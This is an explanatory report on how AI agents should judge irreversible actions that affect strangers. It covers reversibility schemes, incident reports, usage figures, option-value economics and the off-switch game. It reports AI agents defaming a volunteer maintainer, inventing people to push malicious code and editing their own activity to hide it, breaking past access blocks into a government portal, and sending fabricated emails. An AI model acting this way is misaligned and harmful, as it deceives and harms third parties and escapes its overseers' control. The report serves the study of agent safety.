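# How AI agents should weigh irreversible actions that depend on how strangers react

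## What makes an outward action irreversible?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling outside services. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. An agent's tools determine what it can affect. For example, a model can read a receipt without tools, but it needs a connection to the expense system to file one.

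An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A third party is anyone else whom the agent's actions affect and who has given it no instructions. Much of what agents do, such as editing a file or querying a database, affects only systems that the principal controls and never reaches a third party. An outward action has effects beyond those systems. Examples include an email to a supplier, a post on a public forum, and a call to an airline's booking service that changes the airline's records. *Agentic Email* (2026) describes users who already delegate such actions by giving agents access to their mail accounts. The agents draft some replies for approval, send others on their own, and confirm or decline meetings.

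Suppose an agent keeps a small firm's accounts for the owner, its principal. A customer's invoice is overdue, and the agent could send a final demand, the last letter before a creditor turns to legal action. The owner knows whether the invoice is in dispute, but the agent doesn't, because the ledger records only a sum and a date. The agent can draft the letter without committing anyone to anything, but sending it is an outward action, and whether anyone can take it back depends largely on how the customer reacts.

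### Undoable, compensable, final

The usual way of grading actions comes from databases. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which presents a theory of agents whose users change their instructions midway, traces its version to the saga, a 1987 technique for long transactions. A saga splits a job into steps and pairs each step with another that makes up for it if the job later fails.

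An action is undoable if someone can restore the earlier state. Zhai and colleagues call an action a reversible when it has an inverse a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, meaning that the action followed by its inverse has the same effect as doing nothing. For example, deleting a new file reverses its creation. An action is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state but someone can make up for the damage, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. It is final if neither is possible. Zhai and colleagues also count an action as irreversible when the cost of compensation is prohibitive, and they cite a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup as examples.

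However capable the agent is, somebody has to bear the burden of repair if the user's instructions change after the agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new ones. If the action was final, no plan can fully satisfy the new instructions.

The middle grade leaves open who decides whether the damage has been repaired. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the result is acceptable under the user's revised instructions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for agents' tools and requires a repair, at a bounded cost, that leaves only differences the principal accepts. Neither test requires the third party's acceptance. But when strangers bear the damage, satisfying only the principal does not repair it. For example, a firm that sends a wrongful demand and then an apology may regard the matter as closed while the customer is still paying a lawyer.

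### Why the recipient matters

Published schemes disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, also treats a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi classify every intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties as irreversible, along with financial transactions and deploying code to live systems. *POLAR* (2026) computes a reversibility score from 0 to 1 for an agent's tool calls. An exact inverse earns full weight, a compensated action loses a fraction for whatever the compensation fails to recover, and an external side effect scores zero.

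Most of this disagreement comes from assumptions about the recipient. A correction repairs a wrong email if it arrives before the recipient acts on the original, but it does little once the recipient has forwarded that email to a journalist.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A developer can check the first two in advance, from the tool's documentation and the agent's permissions. The third depends on strangers, and it can stop being true a minute after the action. If an agent posts a message in a workspace that the firm shares with a client and deletes it before anyone opens it, the mistake is nearly harmless. If the client has already read the message, passed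 it on or spent money because of it, the agent can still delete the message but can't undo its effect.

*POLAR* partly allows for this by giving certain actions their full score only while a condition on the current state holds, and zero afterwards. A ticket that is refundable until departure would fit. But while an agent can check with a booking system whether a refund is still available, it has no similar way to find out whether a stranger has started to act on a letter. This is a decent argument for the stricter grading, because an agent that cannot see the recipient has no basis for assuming that a correction will arrive in time.

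A drawback of the strict grading is that it puts a thank-you note in the same class as a leaked contract. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility is no substitute for severity, and a compensable action can also do serious harm before the compensation arrives. When an action changes a record and also triggers a notification, they grade it by the record alone, so moving a calendar entry could count as recoverable even though every guest gets an email about it. Sufi reviewed a sample of the scale's draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and matched 75 of 148. Of the 73 mismatches, 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class, and assumptions about outside observation were among the reasons. An assisted review by one coauthor is weak evidence of the labels' accuracy, but it suggests that people who agree on the definitions can still disagree about how much of the outside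 world to count.

### How an effect becomes fixed

An outward action can be irreversible simply because someone learns something from it. People who read a public post still know what it said after it is deleted. If the accounts agent sends the final demand to the wrong address, a stranger learns that the customer owes money, and a second email can't undo that. Backups don't help here because they only restore records.

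Reliance goes further, because the recipient does something they would not otherwise have done. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes such a case. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had travelled. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the answer, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day for $794.98, departing the next day, and on 16 November booked the return for $845.38.

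A correction on 13 November would have come too late for the outward flight and would not have helped much with the return, because Moffatt was already on the other side of the country. The correction came in February 2023, when an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but an update could protect only later customers.

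The tribunal wrote that Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. It found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, accepted that they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The journey could not be undone, but Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot and could put a figure on the harm, won compensation fifteen months later. An agent with an email account and a payment tool can give strangers much more to rely on than this chatbot, which had only answered a question.

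Once other people rely on the result of an action, undoing it can also cause new harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved original. In all four versions of the test, this returned the file to its starting state and erased the second writer's work. Similarly, dropping a database table that an agent had created deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a naive check would have passed.

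Copies make an outward action hard to reverse because someone would have to remove every one. The destination matters more than the command. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out, the same upload of code can be routine or a leak "depending on where it lands". A team can remove code from its private repository, but anyone may have downloaded it from a public one, and the owner has no list of who did.

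The recipient may also be a machine. The agents in *Agentic Email* answer mail on their own, so one firm's final demand may reach another firm's agent, which forwards it to a solicitor or suspends an order before any person at either firm has read it. Such automation shortens, and sometimes eliminates, the time in which deleting or correcting the message would work. It is also hard for the sender to detect, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their classifier handles hidden downstream automation. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) considers a larger-scale case in which many financial agents withdraw deposits at once and set off a bank run, but describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

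### How common irreversible actions are

The best available count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made through the interface its customers use to build on its models. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

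These figures describe one provider's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. A model assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Some of the calls may have been simulations or security tests. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. It also covers all calls, and the share among irreversible ones could be higher or lower.

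The more serious limit is that Claude judged each call in isolation. It did not see what the recipient did next, which decides whether an effect becomes final. The share of calls that are irreversible also doesn't show what share of tasks include one. If an agent reads forty files and then sends one email, only one of its forty-one calls is irreversible, but the task still ends with an action that can't be undone. Software engineering, with its long runs of file edits, made up nearly half of the sample, which lowers the percentage of irreversible calls.

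Waghmare and Sufi count tools instead and get a very different number, labeling 115 of 536 (21.5%) irreversible. The two results are compatible because an agent can have a tool for sending money but mostly use its tools to read files. The tool count relies on draft labels, and it measures what agents could do.

Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's count since. The newer evidence is indirect, and most of it points to growth. Stein examined 177,436 public agent tools and found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of public servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. Downloads don't measure use, though, and a tool that edits a local file counts as changing something, so the rise in irreversible actions could be much smaller.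 Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the number of irreversible actions would increase several times over even if their share stayed at 0.8%.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably the most out of date. Since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have by default used an automated check on most subscription plans instead of asking a person to approve each action. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its apps. The 73% came from a different channel, where the automated check was still optional in August, so any estimate of how far the figure has fallen would be a guess.

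There is especially little data on messages to strangers, partly because of caution. According to The Star's *What are AI agents actually doing?* (2026), Arena, a company that sells data on how people use agents, bars the people it tracks from connecting their agents to email or messaging apps because mistakes there are risky. This protects recipients, but it also means Arena has no record of how often such messages go wrong.

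## What has gone wrong when agents contacted or affected strangers?

There is no systematic record of agents' messages to strangers, so the evidence consists of incidents that recipients complained about or developers disclosed. In some, the agent took an unauthorised action, meaning one outside what its principal's instructions allow, whether or not harm follows. In others, the agent did roughly what its principal had asked, but a stranger suffered or objected.

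### Unwanted thank-you emails

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-designer of the programming language Go, to thank him for his contributions to computing. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals, and publishes what they do. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness."

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the project's logs. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose Pike on its own, found his address in the public records of his programming work and wrote six paragraphs of praise. It had already thanked two other language designers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and it immediately looked for a fourth person. It confirmed that the email to Pike had gone out by checking that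 its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The log entries that Willison published don't show it considering whether Pike would want to hear from it.

Pike responded on the social network Bluesky with abuse aimed at the people behind such machines, and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Some commenters blamed Anthropic because the email carried its model's name, but the company had no part in the experiment. Willison objected that the agents were taking up the time of people outside the project, and that no human had reviewed the emails.

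AI Village had been warned by an earlier incident, which Shoshannah Tekofsky described on its own blog on 21 November. Four Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks, and most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which limited the damage because most of the emails presumably reached nobody.

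After the complaints about Pike's email, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith replied that the team had messaged the agents directly and changed their prompt to forbid unsolicited emails. He conceded that the team should probably have done this when the agents first began emailing organisations. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but said people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* reports that Binksmith also defended watching agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important".

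The new instruction is a fairly weak safeguard because the agents kept their email accounts. Willison first thought that Sage should have removed the accounts. He concluded that the operators would still have to tell the agents not to send emails, because an agent with unrestricted browser access could register a new free account.

### A public attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which outside code changes the project accepts, turned it down. The agent replied in public with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh describing the post as framed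 in the language of oppression.

Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, that the refusal followed from matplotlib's rule that a human must be involved in new contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to practice on. They later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, propose fixes and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on a proposal, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God".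 Under its rules, the agent could not be "an asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game".

The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online, and that when the agent passed on the negative feedback, they replied only "you should act more professional". Nobody can verify this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity log, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Software was therefore very likely doing the work, but the operator could have messaged it at any point in those hours. The agent probably attacked someone on its own, but this has not been proven.

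About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed AI-fabricated quotes to him. It withdrew the article and admitted the error. The agent played no part in this second falsehood, but Ars Technica would not have written the article without the agent's post.

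Shambaugh thinks he got off lightly because he was unusually well prepared, and he writes that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to fear that an obsessive human would come after him. His personal information had already been removed from data brokers' lists, and he had time to write a detailed reply the same day.

The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who had asked for the agent to be shut down and calls the apology half-hearted. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the agent's profile then carried a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", and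 the operator deleted the machines it had run on.

### A security test that reached real people

Sage and the matplotlib agent's operator gave their agents broad goals and little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, set a much narrower task in July 2026 and still lost control of what its agents did to outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

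In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people who pressed a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some of which had harmful content. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them.

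Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In several runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within its intended scope, which may have pushed the agents towards other routes. But that can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still overstepped. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and with earlier models it hadn't been clear that such an instruction was necessary.

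The strangers prevented much of the harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The investigation has found no real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

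The institute urges caution in interpreting these events because it saw only a few of them, under very specific conditions, and its own choices partly enabled them. It also can't tell when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world and when it thought it was in a fictional test. That distinction matters a great deal for judging the model's intentions, but it mattered less to the maintainer, who had real code to review in either case.

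Outside experts drew different lessons. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the agents did as they were asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her reading explains why the agents hacked, but it explains less well why some of them targeted outsiders when the intended solution was available. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep taking unauthorised routes when these look useful. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that nobody was monitoring the tests properly, either in this incident or in recent ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

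AISI has since begun to restrict network access in these tests, and staff must now justify giving agents any internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted.

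### OpenAI's disclosures

An agent can affect strangers without writing to anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* adds that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server.

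OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of deleted data or of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. If that is right, the direct damage was small. But no one stopped the agent at the time, and OpenAI's security team documented the breach only in August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Services Australia had no way of knowing to look for the weakness during the 83 days between the breach and the email.

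The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the aftermath. It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and created a local taskforce on cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports his assurance that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

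The Medicare incident was one of several. In September, OpenAI published six reports under a new disclosure framework, described as the first of their kind in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month, it disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (ABC News, 2026). Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data, and brought the total to 19. OpenAI rated two of the new ones critical but took months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). AISI's figure of 19 is unrelated, since it counts single actions within one test rather than whole cases.

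Another story about an OpenAI product remains an allegation. On 20 September 2026 an X user shared screenshots from a Reddit discussion in which someone claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without being prompted. The post drew more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that anything was sent. The screenshots appear to show the chatbot describing what it had done, but a chatbot can describe an action it never took. A copy of the email in the account's sent folder or, better still, confirmation from the FBI would be stronger evidence.

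### What a check on the text would have caught

A filter that read every message these agents sent and blocked the harmful ones would probably have stopped the post about Shambaugh, which attacked a named volunteer for about 1,100 words. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such things when people ask for them on the companies' own websites. The filter might also have caught the harmful messages in AISI's test and, if it could check facts, many of AI Village's emails to charities and journalists.

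The email to Pike would have passed. It was polite, it disclosed that an AI had written it, and Willison points out no errors in it. Pike was angry that a machine had written to him at all, so rewording the email would not have helped. A rule about whom agents may contact would have stopped it, and AI Village adopted one when it banned unsolicited messages. Such a rule also blocks messages that people would have liked. Willison mentions no complaint from Hejlsberg or van Rossum, who got similar emails the same morning, though they may have ignored them.

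AISI's case included a kind of deception that text filters are poorly suited to detecting. A comment in favour of a code change can look the same whether it comes from a real colleague or a person the agent has invented, so a checker would need to know which accounts the agent had created. In the Medicare case there was no message to read, so a useful check would have had to examine whether the agent had permission to make its requests to the server.

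The cases divide differently by whether the action was authorised. The Medicare breach was not, and neither were the 19 actions in AISI's test. The email to Pike was authorised, because the agent had been told to be kind to people and sent him a kind note. The attack on Shambaugh is hard to classify, since the operator had banned being unpleasant but had also told the agent to respond without asking. Keeping agents within their instructions would therefore not have prevented the AI Village complaints, because the instructions took no account of the people the agents would contact.

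The accounts agent's final demand is more like Pike's email than like the attack on Shambaugh. A text filter would let it through because the sum would match the ledger and the wording would be firm but civil. It is also authorised if the owner has asked the agent to chase late payments. But it does harm if the customer has disputed the invoice or paid it into the wrong account, neither of which would show in the letter's text.

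Even where the text was plainly bad, the damage depended on the recipients. A less careful maintainer might have passed malicious code on to all the project's users. A volunteer who had never heard of AI agents might have spent weeks afraid of a stalker. A filter can block such messages, but it can't estimate from the words alone what would have happened if they had been sent.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

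Published incidents don't show how often agents harm or annoy strangers. Pike is famous, and Shambaugh had the skill and time to investigate and write up what happened to him. If someone gets an odd email from an agent and just deletes it, the incident goes unrecorded. AISI and OpenAI reported their own incidents, and companies that investigate or disclose less will appear to have fewer.

The available figures are little help in estimating how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's review found 19 cases in billions of runs, but these were evaluation and training runs, and reviewers find only what they know to look for. AISI's figure is 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but it comes from one hard hacking test with the filters off and is no guide to an agent that handles invoices. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

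Publicity can also make failures seem more common than they are. Millions of people saw the FBI story, but the email may never have existed. To get a usable failure rate, researchers have to run tests and also count the runs where nothing went wrong.

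## When should an agent act, ask or hold back?

Even without a reliable failure rate, an agent has to decide before each outward action whether to act, ask its principal or hold back. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, starting with whether to build on land that nobody could restore afterward. Their central idea is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

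### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions about developing natural areas. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land and two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. An owner who preserves the land at first can still choose either use in the second period, after learning how much each is worth.

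An owner who ignores this learning works out the average value of each use and settles on the better one in advance. A more patient owner picks the better use once the facts are in. Option value is how much more the patient owner gets on average:

option value = E[max{B(preserve), B(develop)}] − max{E[B(preserve)], E[B(develop)]}

B is the second-period benefit of each use, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. The difference is never negative, because the patient owner does at least as well whatever the facts turn out to be. This doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

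Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 book, using the example of a widget factory. Suppose the factory costs £1,000 to build and would earn £100 this year, then either £150 or £50 every year forever, with equal odds. At 10% interest, the expected earnings are worth £1,100 today, so building now would make an average profit of £100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if earnings are high, for a profit of £650. The chance of that is one half, so after discounting by a year, waiting is worth about £295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

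Fisher shows that the land model and the factory model reduce to the same formula. Waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something and is still free to act on it. For an agent, this means that waiting is worthwhile only if the action is hard to reverse and the agent or its principal will learn something in time that could change the decision. If the action is easy to reverse, the agent can act now and correct the result later. If nothing new will arrive, waiting only delays the same choice. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the resulting rule for investors, which is to commit only when waiting costs more than the information gained is worth.

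Information doesn't always arrive by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original model assumed it would come whether or not the land was developed. That assumption only partly fits the accounts agent. A payment may arrive while the agent waits, but waiting won't show how the customer would react to a final demand. The owner is usually the agent's best source of information, but the owner's time costs money.

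There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and people's answers about hypothetical payments are a weak guide to what they would actually pay.

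### The final demand in numbers

Some invented figures show how this works for the accounts agent. If the customer pays after receiving the final demand, the firm gains £500. If the customer takes offence and leaves, the firm loses £4,000 in future business. The chance of leaving, p, is 0.1, and holding back is worth nothing either way. Sending the letter is then worth

0.9 × £500 − 0.1 × £4,000 = £50.

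An agent that compared only sending the letter with staying silent would send it. But suppose the owner knows whether this customer would leave, perhaps from a conversation not recorded in the ledger, and answering the agent takes £20 of the owner's time. If the agent asks, it sends the letter only when the customer will pay, so asking is worth 0.9 × £500 − £20 = £430. Before subtracting the £20, the owner's answer raises the expected result from £50 to £450. This £400 difference is the value of information, the most the agent should spend on the answer.

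The result changes if the action is compensable. If the firm could put a mistaken email right for £100, with a phone call and a small discount, sending would be worth 0.9 × £500 − 0.1 × £100 = £440, while asking would still be worth £430. With the same chance of a mistake (p = 0.1), asking is better only if a mistake costs more than £200 to repair.

The same comparison works for any p:

| Choice | Worth in pounds | At p = 0.1 |
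|---|---|---|
| Send | 500(1 − p) − 4,000p | 50 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 500(1 − p) − 20 | 430 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than sending when the expected loss it prevents, 4,000p, exceeds its cost of 20, which happens when p > 0.5%. Asking is better than holding back when the expected gain, 500(1 − p), exceeds 20, which happens when p < 96%. The agent should therefore send the letter if p is below 0.5%, ask if p is between 0.5% and 96%, and hold back if p is above 96%, because the owner would almost certainly say no.

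The lower limit is the cost of the question divided by the loss it could prevent. The £500 doesn't affect this limit, so a more profitable letter is no reason to skip the question. If the question costs £200, because the owner is with a client or has to look through old correspondence, the lower limit rises to 5% and the upper limit falls to 60%. If it costs more than about £444, asking is never worthwhile, and the agent should send the letter if p is below 11% and otherwise hold back.

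Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, derives a limit of the same form. In one example, a warehouse robot has detected that a shelf will collapse if it grabs an item at speed, but it doesn't know how much its operator cares about safety compared with speed. Asking counts as a loss of 100, and the accident would be a loss of 840 for a safety-minded operator, so the robot should ask if there is more than about a 12% chance that the operator is safety-minded.

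The lower limit matters most for actions that an agent repeats. Suppose it sends 1,000 routine reminders, each with p at 0.3%. Asking about every one would cost £20,000 and save about three customers, worth £12,000 in total. This is over-asking, which means seeking permission when the principal would have wanted the agent to go ahead. The agent could still ask about the few customers whose records look unusual, since p is higher for them.

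These limits depend on knowing p, which an agent seldom does with strangers, and they leave out the harm a wrongful demand does to the customer.

### When holding back is irreversible too

Assigning a value of zero to holding back assumes that the firm is no worse off if the letter never goes out, which is often false. A creditor who misses a legal deadline may lose the claim for good, and a warning that arrives after the harm cannot prevent it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning came 83 days after the breach.

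The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet keeps warming, and the warming may also be irreversible. Waiting therefore provides information without preserving every option.

In the running example, suppose that the owner can't be reached and that the final demand is also the firm's last chance to preserve a separate claim worth £2,000. This raises the value of p below which the agent should send the letter from 11% to about 56%. An agent programmed to do nothing whenever the owner fails to reply will lose the claim in many cases where sending the letter was clearly better.

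Asking also takes time, even if the owner answers, and the £500 may become uncollectable while the agent waits. Leaving the separate claim aside, at p = 10% asking is still better unless the chance of this exceeds about 84%, because asking guards against such a large loss. At p = 1%, a chance of just over 4% is enough to make sending better. Delay is therefore a good reason not to ask about actions that are probably harmless, but a much weaker one when a serious loss is reasonably likely.

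*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, says that delay often reduces the benefits of an action gradually and sometimes closes the opportunity. An agent should therefore estimate what will be lost by a certain date if it stays silent, just as it would estimate the effects of any other action. It can also ask early, since waiting for an answer about Friday's deadline does much less harm on Monday than later in the week.

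### The off-switch game

The argument for asking also appears in research on whether an AI would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that a machine has a reason to defer to people if it tries to give them what they want but is unsure what that is.

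In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. The robot then gains from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, by

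Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the final demand, the terms are 0.9 × £500 = £450 and 0.1 × £4,000 = £400, so Δ is £400. This is the value of information described earlier, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that free information never has negative expected value.

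The theorem assumes that the human knows whether the action is good and answers accordingly, that answering takes no time or effort, and that the human and the robot play the game once. It also assumes that the robot shares the human's goal and has a sensible starting belief about U. Most published objections drop one of these assumptions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with the human's judgement. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. They modelled a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting becomes

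Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if it is uncertain and the human's approval tracks what is actually good. It stops deferring if it is confident and the human's decisions are close to random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

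Even a small rate of error in a person's answers can give an agent reason to act without asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example by Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking.

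The accounts agent could tolerate a far less reliable owner. If a share ε of the owner's answers is wrong in either direction, asking is worth 430 − 850ε pounds, which stays above the £50 from sending until the owner is wrong about 45% of the time. Asking had little to offer in the hotel case because Rob is nearly sure that Alice will like the hotel and the worst outcome is mild. Neth's objection is therefore strongest when the agent is confident, which is unfortunate because people most need to stop an agent that is wrongly confident.

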